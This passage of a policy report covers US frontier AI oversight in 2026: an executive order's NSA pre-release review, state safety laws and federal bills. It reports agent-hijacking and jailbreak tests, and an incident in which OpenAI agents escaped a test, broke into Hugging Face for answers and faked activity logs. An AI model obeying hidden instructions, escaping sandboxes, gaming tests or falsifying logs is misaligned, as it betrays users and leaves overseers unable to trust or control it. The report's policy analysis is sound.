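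To measure security, they tested for agent hijacking. They gave agents an ordinary job, hid a malicious instruction, such as an order to send out users' passwords, in the material the agents had to read, and measured how often they obeyed it. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were about twelve times as likely to obey the hidden instruction as agents built on the American frontier models. Staff also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording a request to get round a model's training. Under the jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

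The evaluation also counted how often the models repeated Chinese Communist Party narratives that the staff judged inaccurate or misleading. Buyers may reasonably want to know this, but the count depends more on the evaluators' judgement than the hijacking test does. A government that promotes American AI also has an interest in the results of such comparisons. The public benchmarks help because sceptics can rerun them.

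### Executive Order 14409, step by step

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), treats AI as both a strategic asset and an emerging means of attack. Anthropic's announcement of its Claude Mythos model in April had alarmed officials about what AI could do for hackers. Most of the order is about defending computer systems. Section 3, in the text published as the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up the review of new models:

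1. **Benchmark.** The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian networks, develop a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models.
2. **Threshold.** The NSA director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and other defence officials.
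3. **Designation.** A developer can ask the government whether a model it is still developing meets that threshold.
4. **Access.** The developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. **Partners.** The developer and the government together select the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can use it to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

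The last step explains much of the design. A model that is good at finding software flaws is useful to both attackers and defenders, so defenders benefit from a head start. In the same order, Trump told agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cyber tools, including covered models where appropriate. He also ordered a clearinghouse, since named GOLD EAGLE, through which government and industry coordinate how they find software flaws and distribute fixes.

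The 30 days cover only the period before trusted partners receive a model, so the full delay before a public launch can be longer. If a developer plans to give a covered model to trusted partners on 1 November, the government could have it from 2 October. The partners might then use it for several weeks before anyone else could buy it, and the order puts no limit on that stage. According to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR, a draft in May would have given the government up to 90 days, while some in industry had pushed for 14.

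BGR also notes that the May draft left Commerce, NIST's parent department, out of the chain of consultation. The signed order includes Commerce, through NIST's director, in designing the overall system. But the NSA director is not required to consult NIST on the threshold, so the government's civilian testers have no guaranteed say in which models count as dangerous.

The benchmark also covers only cyber capability. A model that was mediocre at hacking but gave excellent advice on growing a pathogen could fall below the threshold, leaving the NIST centre to detect the biological risk under its own agreements.

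All of the order's provisions for developers are voluntary. Section 3(c) rules out using section 3 to create a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit. The order sets no penalty for a developer that does not share its model, and no test result gives the NSA director or anyone else the power to block a release. A high score leads to a request for access, which the developer can refuse. The order also gives developers no rights that they can enforce in court, so a developer that believes the NSA has misjudged its model cannot use the order to challenge the result.

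### Seven secret pages

The order gave officials 60 days to design the framework (the detailed terms on which companies would take part), and they met the deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August the White House went through the final version with a larger group that included Meta and Nvidia, and the companies present agreed to it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026).

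Officials did not plan to publish the framework, and the order does not require them to. Most of what is publicly known about its contents comes from Axios' *Scoop* (2026), which cites people briefed on the meetings. By their account, the framework defines a covered model as a closed one with state-of-the-art capabilities that poses national security risks, but does not clearly define "state of the art" or "national security risk". During the 30 days, the model stays in a high-security environment, with limits on employees' access and detailed logs of who uses it. Officials from several agencies share the review. They also encouraged companies to submit models that are as close to release as possible.

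Testing a nearly finished model gives the most accurate picture of what customers will get, but it leaves little time to change anything.

Excluding open models is harder to defend on security grounds. Nobody can recall published weights if a danger is discovered after release, whereas a company can still restrict a closed model, so an open model would seem to need the earlier check. Officials may have had other reasons. Axios notes that Nvidia, whose chief executive supports open-source models, took part in the meetings, and that rapid progress by Chinese developers had reopened the debate over such models.

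Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, filed a Freedom of Information Act request for the document in August and sued on 1 September, seeking the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). The government's first response, two weeks later, ran to 132 pages. Almost all of it was blacked out, but there were signs that the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the US chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had been involved (Marcus, 2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

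The two sides then agreed on what to search for, but on 30 October the Office of the National Cyber Director withheld every record it found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the letter and its accompanying index. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July. Another record, also seven pages, is a draft executive order from May, which the government identified as the record covering the framework's legal authority. The remaining 28 records, totalling 46 pages, are nearly all emails telling AI companies which trusted partners had clearance to use a covered model before release.

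Even without their contents, those emails show that the government has been clearing partners in practice, and that the candidates come from customer lists that the companies submit. The earliest email is dated 25 June, five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were deciding who could use new models before they had settled the rules for doing so.

As of early November, the government had released nothing of substance, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on whether the government may keep the records secret.

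### What the secrecy protects

There are good reasons to keep the benchmark itself classified. A developer that knew the questions could prepare its model for them, as with AISI's unpublished tests. A hostile state might learn from them which kinds of attack American officials fear most, or which software flaws they know about but have not yet fixed. The names of the trusted partners are also sensitive, because a spy could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful hacking tool to choose targets.

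The government goes further in its formal grounds, stating in its letter that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". It also relies on a 2015 law on sharing cybersecurity information, the confidentiality of the customer lists, and the privileges that protect presidential communications, internal deliberation and legal advice.

These arguments apply better to the tests and the customer lists than to the framework. Officials have already discussed the framework's terms with several private companies. Much of it presumably deals with confidentiality, security and intellectual property, because the order requires rules on those subjects. A developer that was not at the meeting needs to know whether its next model is covered, and it could learn that without seeing any test questions.

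Tech Policy Press' *Five questions the US government should answer* proposes a compromise in which officials would keep the hacking tests classified but publish a screen, based on computing power or capability and updated over time, so that developers could tell whether to expect a review. A screen based on computing power would have the weaknesses of any compute threshold, but it would still be better than leaving a small developer to guess. Since the screen would only select models for testing, a model selected by mistake would face an unnecessary review rather than a blocked launch.

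### Voluntary on paper

The strongest criticism is that companies cannot really refuse. In *The Many Open Questions*, published on the legal site Lawfare, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto AI model licensing system". Conner makes the argument more fully in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, written for the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, and bases it on a sequence of events rather than on the wording of the order.

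On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to them. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 but, at the government's request, offered it only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. In Conner's view, these steps together amount to a licensing regime, though none does alone, because every developer has now seen what can happen to a company that displeases the government.

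The White House rejects this description. An official told CNBC that the White House does not approve AI releases by private companies, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). This is legally correct. A licence permits an act that would otherwise be unlawful, and nobody has pointed to a law that OpenAI would have broken by launching GPT-5.6 on 26 June. But the same report describes the government as deciding which organisations could use the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves.

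OpenAI's statement, quoted in RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026), suggests that it complied without much enthusiasm. The company opposed making such vetting the "long-term default" but considered cooperation the best route to a wider release.

*A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*, an essay by hightechir, identifies incentives within the order that add to the pressure from export controls. The threshold is secret, so a developer can only find out whether its model is covered by approaching the government. Officials also help to choose who gets early access, which makes participation commercially valuable. The essay concedes that the framework could instead become irrelevant because nobody has to follow it. A source familiar with the discussions told Axios, in *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), that the framework depends on companies wanting to be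 in the government's "good graces". That may motivate a firm with federal contracts to protect, but would have little effect on one that does no business with the federal government.

Some of the harshest critics are on the right. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) describes the order as creating an involuntary preapproval regime in practice. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, worries that officials could ask for conditions on what a model may say in return for a launch. A developer loses revenue every week it waits, so it might agree, and nobody outside would know. Conner similarly fears that the government could quietly clear one political party's committee as a trusted partner and leave out the other's.

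Lawyers also question the order's legal basis. In *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, Heath (2026) argues that the order rests on broad executive discretion and bypasses ordinary rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a draft rule, answers comments and can be made to defend the rule in court. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, discussed in a Lawfare interview why the executive lacks clear authority for mandatory vetting. He and a co-author had proposed that the NIST centre run voluntary tests instead.

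*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, is more favourable. It calls the benchmark a firmer basis for reviewing models than Biden's 2023 order, because it can show whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold. Congress could one day attach a legal duty to that measurement. This is a fair point about the design, but outsiders cannot judge how good the benchmark is.

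"De facto licensing" seems to describe accurately how the government treated GPT-5.6, based on the evidence from June and July 2026. It is less certain that every later launch has followed the same course, because the records that would show this are among those withheld. The arrangement is in one respect worse for developers than a real licence, because a licensing law would normally include published criteria, a deadline for a decision and a right of appeal.

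### Who checks the NSA

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) raises a different objection, which would apply even if every company took part willingly. In its interpretation, the NSA director both sets the standard for a covered model and decides whether a particular model meets it, and no outside expert is in a position to catch a mistake. The order's wording is less clear. The sentence that names the director comes directly after the setting of the threshold, and the order does not specify who applies the threshold to each model. But it names no other judge, and officials have not explained how the work is divided.

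As a remedy, the paper proposes bringing in federally funded research and development centres, which are non-profit or university-run laboratories that work for a government sponsor under long-term agreements. It names four candidates: MITRE's National Security Engineering Center, the Center for Communications and Computing at the Institute for Defense Analyses, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute. All four have worked on AI and cybersecurity and already have secure facilities and technical staff.

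Under the proposal, the Defense Department would designate qualified centres as third-party assessors, and federal agencies would keep the final decision. This arrangement is based on FedRAMP, the government's programme for approving cloud computing services, in which an assessor examines the product and officials then authorise its use. NIST would also consult the NSA and CISA and then publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does. A water company or a hospital network could then see why it had or had not qualified.

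These centres would be independent of the developers, because their agreements restrict outside work and they do not depend on developers' fees as a commercial auditor might. They would be much less independent of the government. The NSA sponsors the centre at the Institute for Defense Analyses, so that centre would have to tell its main client when the client was wrong. Assigning the work to a laboratory with a different sponsor would reduce this problem, but the Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would still pay for it.

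The department is also in a legal and political fight with one of the developers, Anthropic. It began in February, according to Conner, and the administration has since gone to court to defend its attempt to label the company a supply-chain risk. There is no evidence that the dispute has affected any decision on Anthropic's models, but a company in that position would have good reason to want a second opinion from outside the department.

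Time is a further difficulty. The paper considers the added delay and expense of an extra assessor manageable, but FedRAMP reviews have often taken months, and the government has a covered model for at most 30 days before the partners receive it. An assessor would probably have to work alongside the NSA on the same tests, or check the benchmark between launches rather than each result. Checking the benchmark would address the main worry, that a flawed test could go unnoticed for years.

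### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October 2026 Trump announced another body, the "Super Intelligence Force". The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) lead it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). Vice President JD Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, are also members (Carter, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*, 2026). Trump said the group would consult AI companies, infrastructure operators, consumers, public interest groups and religious organisations (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

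The choice of leaders matters more than the name. Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, but has no named role in the June order's review of models. The FTC, a regulator, can act against companies for unfair or deceptive practices. It could bring a case if a developer misled customers about a product's safety, which neither the NIST centre nor the NSA can do. Such a case would normally follow a release and would concern what the company had told people rather than how the model had scored in tests.

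A presidential task force has no legal powers beyond those its members already hold. It can settle disagreements between agencies, which is useful when the Treasury, the NSA, CISA, Commerce and several White House offices are all involved in the same review. The NIST centre and the security agencies remain responsible for the testing.

When the force began work in mid-October, it made one new demand of developers, that they report incidents, and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). As with the framework, the companies' main reason to comply is their wish to stay on good terms with the administration. The force's 120-day period ends around mid-February 2027.

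## American state laws: published safety plans, incident reports and audits

The federal review of new models is voluntary, and its terms are not public. Three states have instead imposed binding duties on frontier developers in published statutes. California enacted the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called S.B. 53, in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December, and Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or S.B. 315.

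All three laws require large developers to publish a plan for managing severe risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents to a state office. State officials read what companies send them but do not test models, and none of the laws lets them stop a release because a model is dangerous. Only Illinois will require an outside auditor to check that a developer followed its plan.

### The bill that failed first

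California's first attempt was much stricter. State senator Scott Wiener's bill, S.B. 1047, would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost of at least $100 million. It would have required their developers to get annual outside audits and be able to shut a model down completely. It would also have imposed duties on companies that rent out computing clusters. Eight Californian members of Congress wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom that the risks were "hypothetical", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous.

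Newsom also commissioned a group of experts, who published the California Report on Frontier AI Policy in June 2025. They recommended transparency, third-party testing and whistleblower protection, under the slogan "trust but verify". The next month Wiener expanded S.B. 53 to follow their advice (Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*). The California State Assembly's privacy committee described the expanded bill as "much narrower than its predecessor".

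### One template

New York's legislature passed its own version of RAISE in June 2025. Amendments signed in March 2026 replaced much of it with California's wording, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Illinois used the same template, so the three laws share most of their definitions.

A frontier developer is anyone who trains a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Large frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, have heavier duties. A start-up with revenue of $40 million and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations would not need a safety plan, but it would have to report serious incidents and publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended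 uses.

The California statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires large developers to publish a safety framework. The framework must explain how the company sets its capability thresholds, what it does when a model crosses one, how it uses outside assessors, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use. The company chooses the thresholds itself, and it can change the framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. With each new frontier model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results.

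A developer that violates its own framework breaks the law. This usefully makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also rewards vague drafting, because it is easier to show that a company broke a promise to do three weeks of outside testing than a promise to consider it. New York requires somewhat more than the other states on this point, since its framework must describe "in detail" how the developer handles each subject.

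Every three months, or on another agreed or notified schedule, large developers also send the state a confidential summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The main differences between the laws are these:

| | California S.B. 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois S.B. 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
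| Incident reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and the Attorney General |
| Usual deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
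| Developers pay the running costs | No | Yes | Yes |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | Yes |

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three laws shorten the reporting deadline to 24 hours and require the developer to tell the appropriate public authority. Only a state's attorney general can sue for the main penalties. For any company large enough to face it, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue, so bad publicity is probably the stronger deterrent.

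New York and Illinois also bar large developers from operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires little more than the company's owners, addresses and contacts, so filing is closer to registration than to licensing. In Illinois, the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

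The compute cut-off is a more serious weakness. Anthropic said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models it released that year fell below 10²⁶ operations, which would put them outside these laws even if the company itself is covered. The California Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the definitions by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It has to consider whether people outside a company could verify that a model is covered, which they mostly cannot do now. The legislature would have to amend the statute for any recommended change to take effect.

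### What counts as a catastrophe

The three laws define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

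*Toward a Federal Framework*, an August 2026 study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, compares this definition with others. It covers nine frameworks: six state bills, the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, the voluntary commitments that AI companies signed in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. Under all nine, developers are expected to have a safety framework, publish it in some form, assess risks and reduce them. Nearly all include security measures.

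American state bills and the European code differ over which harms to govern. Several earlier state bills set a threshold of 100 deaths, and S.B. 1047 counted damage of $500 million or more. The European code treats a single death, a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a violation of fundamental rights as a serious incident. If a model helped attackers cut off a city's electricity for a day, the developer might have to report it in Europe even if the damage was far below $500 million.

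CSIS attributes much of the agreement to the same companies, academics and advocacy groups taking part in every negotiation. The stronger duties tended to drop out during these negotiations. An early version of RAISE would have barred developers from deploying high-risk models in New York, but the final law does not. The bill also lost its whistleblower protections, which California and Illinois have.

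### The hack that nobody had to report

A high bar makes sense for deciding which dangers a safety plan must address. The laws also apply it to most incident reports, where it makes much less sense. They recognise four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
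- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk, and outside an evaluation designed to provoke that behaviour.

If a thief copied a frontier model's weights, these laws would therefore not require the developer to tell the state until somebody was hurt.

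The first hard case came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped from an internal test and broke into Hugging Face to find the answers. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, apply the definition to this incident. Nobody was injured and the known losses were small, so only the fourth category could apply. They consider it arguable both that the agents deceived OpenAI and that the exception for evaluations does not apply, because the test was meant to measure hacking. The hardest condition to meet is the increase in catastrophic risk. A company may need a long investigation to know whether all these conditions hold, although a report is meant to start such an investigation.

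Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, was firmer, telling an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the hack "did not meet the threshold". Later that month METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, published an investigation. Mission Local reports that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, which strengthens the case that they deceived their developer. Their effect on catastrophic risk is still debatable.

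California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the hack. OpenAI had opposed S.B. 53, but in August it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Fortune raised the suspicion that tougher rules would also protect OpenAI from competitors. OpenAI may want better safety, protection from competitors or both, but requiring companies to report break-ins would be useful whoever proposed it.

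In February the Midas Project, a watchdog group, publicly accused OpenAI of breaching S.B. 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own framework required. According to Fortune, OpenAI had rated the model a high cybersecurity risk, which under the framework called for measures against deception and sabotage by the model itself. OpenAI denied breaking the law. No penalty under S.B. 53 is publicly known. At the August hearing, the committee's chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

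All three states exempt incident reports and internal-use summaries from public records laws. The public will get annual reports with anonymised totals, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

### The people who read the reports

California's incident reports arrive through a portal run by the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, part of the Office of Emergency Services. The California Governor's Office (2026) describes the centre as the state's hub for cyber threat intelligence. An earlier draft of S.B. 53 would have sent the reports to the attorney general instead. In the centre's February 2025 account of its spending, the first item on its list of gaps to close was a map of the state's own computer systems (Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center Expenditures and Activities* (2025)). The centre's cybersecurity experience is useful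 for handling a break-in, but much less so for judging whether a company tested properly for biological risks.

S.B. 53 gives the office no dedicated AI staff or budget, but the office has begun to acquire some expertise. Michael Chen, an Oxford researcher who contributed to *Trust but Verify*, the Carnegie Endowment's study of the law, now works at the office. Two other people connected with the study have joined developers. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar went to Anthropic and Dean Ball went to OpenAI.

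New York has the better arrangement on paper. It will have a dedicated office within the department that supervises banks and insurers, with the power to make rules and with its costs shared among large developers. Illinois will also charge developers, but it gives the work to its emergency management agency. Neither law sets a minimum number of technical staff. It is too early to judge either office, because New York's law and the first part of Illinois's take effect only in January 2027.

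California and Illinois do not give these agencies a right to demand a model, its test logs or the redacted parts of a published document. A developer may redact its documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years. An attorney general who opened a case could presumably obtain more, but would need a reason to open one.

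### The audit clause

An outside auditor could supply some of the missing expertise, and legislators have tried several times to require one. S.B. 1047 would have required annual audits, but it did not become law. The first version of RAISE also required third-party audits, but the requirement met what CSIS calls "fierce opposition" and was left out of the signed text. CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows that an earlier version of California's S.B. 53 required annual audits from 2030, with a summary to the attorney general within 30 days. Legislators removed this requirement before the final vote. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) attributes the weakening of the bill to lobbying by the technology industry. As passed, S.B. 53 requires a developer only to disclose the extent to which it used outside evaluators.

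Illinois kept its audit clause, which requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the auditor to show competence, including experience of employing or contracting with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays the fee, which cannot depend on the audit's result.

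The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the developer has published under the act. The developer can require auditors to read them on its premises, and can restrict note-taking and copying. The act does not specify whether "materials" include the model itself. An auditor could probably do the audit without running the model, because the audit checks whether the developer complied with the act's rules on frameworks, disclosure and honest statements.

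The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied, explain any material deviations, assess the developer's internal controls and describe the methods used. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. Officials can ask to see the report, but it is still subject to redactions, so the auditor may know much more than the government. A bad report does not trigger any action by itself, although the attorney general could use it to sue the developer for violating its framework.

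The main argument for the clause, made by the law firm Akerman, is that California and New York have no clear mechanism for checking that developers follow their own frameworks. At an Illinois legislative hearing covered by CNHI, a supporter of the bill pointed out that three leading companies had reported that their own models could give meaningful help in building a biological weapon. If a company's own tests show such a danger, it matters a great deal whether the promised safeguards exist. The Daily Herald reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported the bill.

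Critics worry about cost and fragmentation. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes the act as adding to a patchwork of state rules. Congress could override those rules. If it does not, Illinois will accept compliance with an equivalent federal rule, but only if that rule also requires independent audits.

CSIS fears that putting duties and possible penalties on evaluators could drive independent researchers away. The penalties in the enrolled Illinois text fall on developers, which partly addresses this concern. A more basic objection is that a company with a weak plan could pass its audit every year, because the auditor is not asked to judge the plan's quality. It is also uncertain whether there will be enough qualified auditors by 2028.

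Wiener now says that S.B. 1047 would have covered the Hugging Face incident. He may be right about reporting, but an annual audit might well have missed a fault that appeared in a test environment between audits. Newsom's office replies that S.B. 53 "was designed to be updated".

### Can disclosure replace testing?

Ziosi and colleagues make the best case for starting with disclosure. S.B. 53 is supposed to produce the evidence that legislators can use to write later rules.

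A defender could add that even an office with a small staff may oversee companies fairly well if watchdogs and insiders do some of the checking. The Midas Project could make its complaint because OpenAI had published a framework to compare with the release. In California, employees who manage safety risks can report a violation to the attorney general, with legal protection against retaliation, and a company that makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk can be fined.

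This works when the evidence of a breach is public or an employee is willing to speak. Suppose a developer promises outside testing for biological risks in its framework, then reports that the testers found no serious danger in a new model. An official can confirm that the report includes a summary of the tests. An auditor in Illinois could read the full report behind that summary and confirm that the tests took place. But both could find the paperwork in order even if the testers had only two days and a model that refused most of their questions. Someone with AISI's skills and access would have to rerun the tests to discover that the result meant little.

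The Hugging Face case weakens the defence of the law because the law's main purpose was to produce evidence, and here it failed to do so. The public learned the details because Hugging Face and OpenAI chose to disclose them and OpenAI gave investigators access. Mission Local reports that those investigators agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded. A state with proper investigative powers would not have had to accept such limits.

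Ziosi and colleagues want California to go beyond its present law by strengthening its system of evaluation and assessment and making sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Their recommendations imply that the state has so far done more to build trust than to set up verification.

Some of the fixes would require little effort. Arnold and Llerena propose requiring companies to report stolen weights and loss of control even when nobody is hurt. Companies could send a short notice first if a full report would interfere with containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena would also let officials refine the rules, investigate serious cases, and share what they learn with people able to assess it, including federal agencies and AISI.

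A state that shared its information in this way would not need a testing institute of its own. California and Illinois expressly allow officials to forward incident reports to the federal government, but do not expressly allow them to forward the quarterly summaries on internal use. New York allows its office to share both with other government bodies. The summaries may matter more than the incident reports, because they cover models that a company is already using but has not yet released.

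## Bills in Congress: who would test and who could stop a release

Congress could replace most of what California, New York and Illinois have put in place. Some federal proposals of 2026 would pre-empt the state laws, so states could no longer enforce them, and nearly all would change who tests frontier models or who can act on the results. None has become law. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes "limited movement toward enacted legislation", despite the many AI bills in Congress. Any bill not passed before the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse.

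| Proposal | What it would create | Status |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9363 | Voluntary tests by a NIST centre with no power over developers | Committee text, June 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Checks by licensed private assessors; the commerce secretary could suspend a model | Introduced July 2026, in committee |
| Senator Cantwell's principles | NIST standards, with continuous testing by government and private testers | Principles without bill text, October 2026 |
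| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Compulsory tests by the Energy Department before release | Introduced 2025, not passed |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Homeland Security could order emergency action against a model | Introduced July 2026, not passed |
| OpenAI's blueprint | A compulsory test by the NIST centre, which could not block release | Company proposal, June 2026 |

### A centre that could not regulate

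H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the NIST centre into law, so a commerce secretary could no longer abolish it or rewrite its duties alone. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), dated 22 June, replaces the bill's original wording. Under this text, the centre could run both classified and unclassified tests if the developer agreed. Within 180 days, it would also have to publish a definition of the systems it covers, whereas the NSA keeps its threshold secret and developers have to guess it.

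The committee text authorises $20 million a year, less than a third of AISI's budget, and the whole arrangement would expire after five years. The centre could hire as many ordinary staff as its budget allowed, but only 15 scientists and engineers on special terms, with pay up to the vice president's salary.

The centre would have no power to make or enforce rules. The bill would also bar federal, state, local and tribal governments from regulating an activity using information that a developer gave the centre about it. If a developer told the centre that its new model had helped novices grow a dangerous virus, the director could warn the National Security Council, but a regulator who wanted to restrict the model would have to find the evidence elsewhere. It is unclear whether the bar also covers results from the centre's own tests of a model on loan from a developer.

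The bar would probably make companies more candid, which is the main argument for keeping AISI's access voluntary. But it would apply even to grave findings, and it could weaken other laws. If Congress also gave officials an emergency power over dangerous models, they might be unable to use it based on what the company had told the government's testers.

A Senate bill from Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, is similar. It would write the centre into law, set up a programme of shared test facilities and keep most of the work voluntary, according to Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). A narrower bill from August, covered in MeriTalk's *Bipartisan House Bill Would Task NIST With Tracking Self-Improving AI* (2026), would help federal evaluators track how well models can do AI research by themselves.

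### From the June draft to the FRONTIER Act

In early June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a 269-page text that would have required twice-yearly audits of the leading developers. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), it would also have pre-empted state laws for three years. The pre-emption applied to laws on developing AI, while states could still regulate how people use it.

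Unions and consumer groups opposed the draft, and some conservatives disliked it just as much. Representative Chip Roy of Texas called federal pre-emption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

Obernolte and Trahan then wrote the FRONTIER Act, a shorter bill that covers only severe risks, and introduced it on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists it as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee.

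The FRONTIER Act uses much of the states' template, including the cut-off of 10²⁶ operations and nearly the same definition of catastrophic risk, but sorts developers into three tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must report serious incidents and publish a report on each new model. A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development over three years, must also publish a safety framework and have a third party audit its compliance every year. A developer with revenue above $5 billion and spending above $10 billion must also hire an independent verification organisation (IVO), a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department.

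According to Policy Gradients, a newsletter from the Foundation for American Innovation, the auditor checks whether a company followed its own plan, while the IVO judges whether the plan and the company's practices are good enough. The IVO's review addresses the main weakness of the Illinois audit, which a company with a poor plan could pass every year. Under the bill, safety measures are good enough if they leave a model's expected benefits greater than its catastrophic risk. Assessors have no established way to weigh cheaper software against a small chance of an epidemic, so two competent IVOs could easily disagree.

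The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would also fill a gap in the states' incident rules by requiring developers to report stolen weights or loss of control of a model within 72 hours, whether or not anyone was hurt. The Hugging Face hack would probably have been reportable, although the bill does not define "loss of control".

The bill creates an under secretary of commerce for AI security to license the assessors and read the reports, but authorises no specific budget for that work. It gives the NIST centre no role and does not require any official to test a model.

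### An emergency stop

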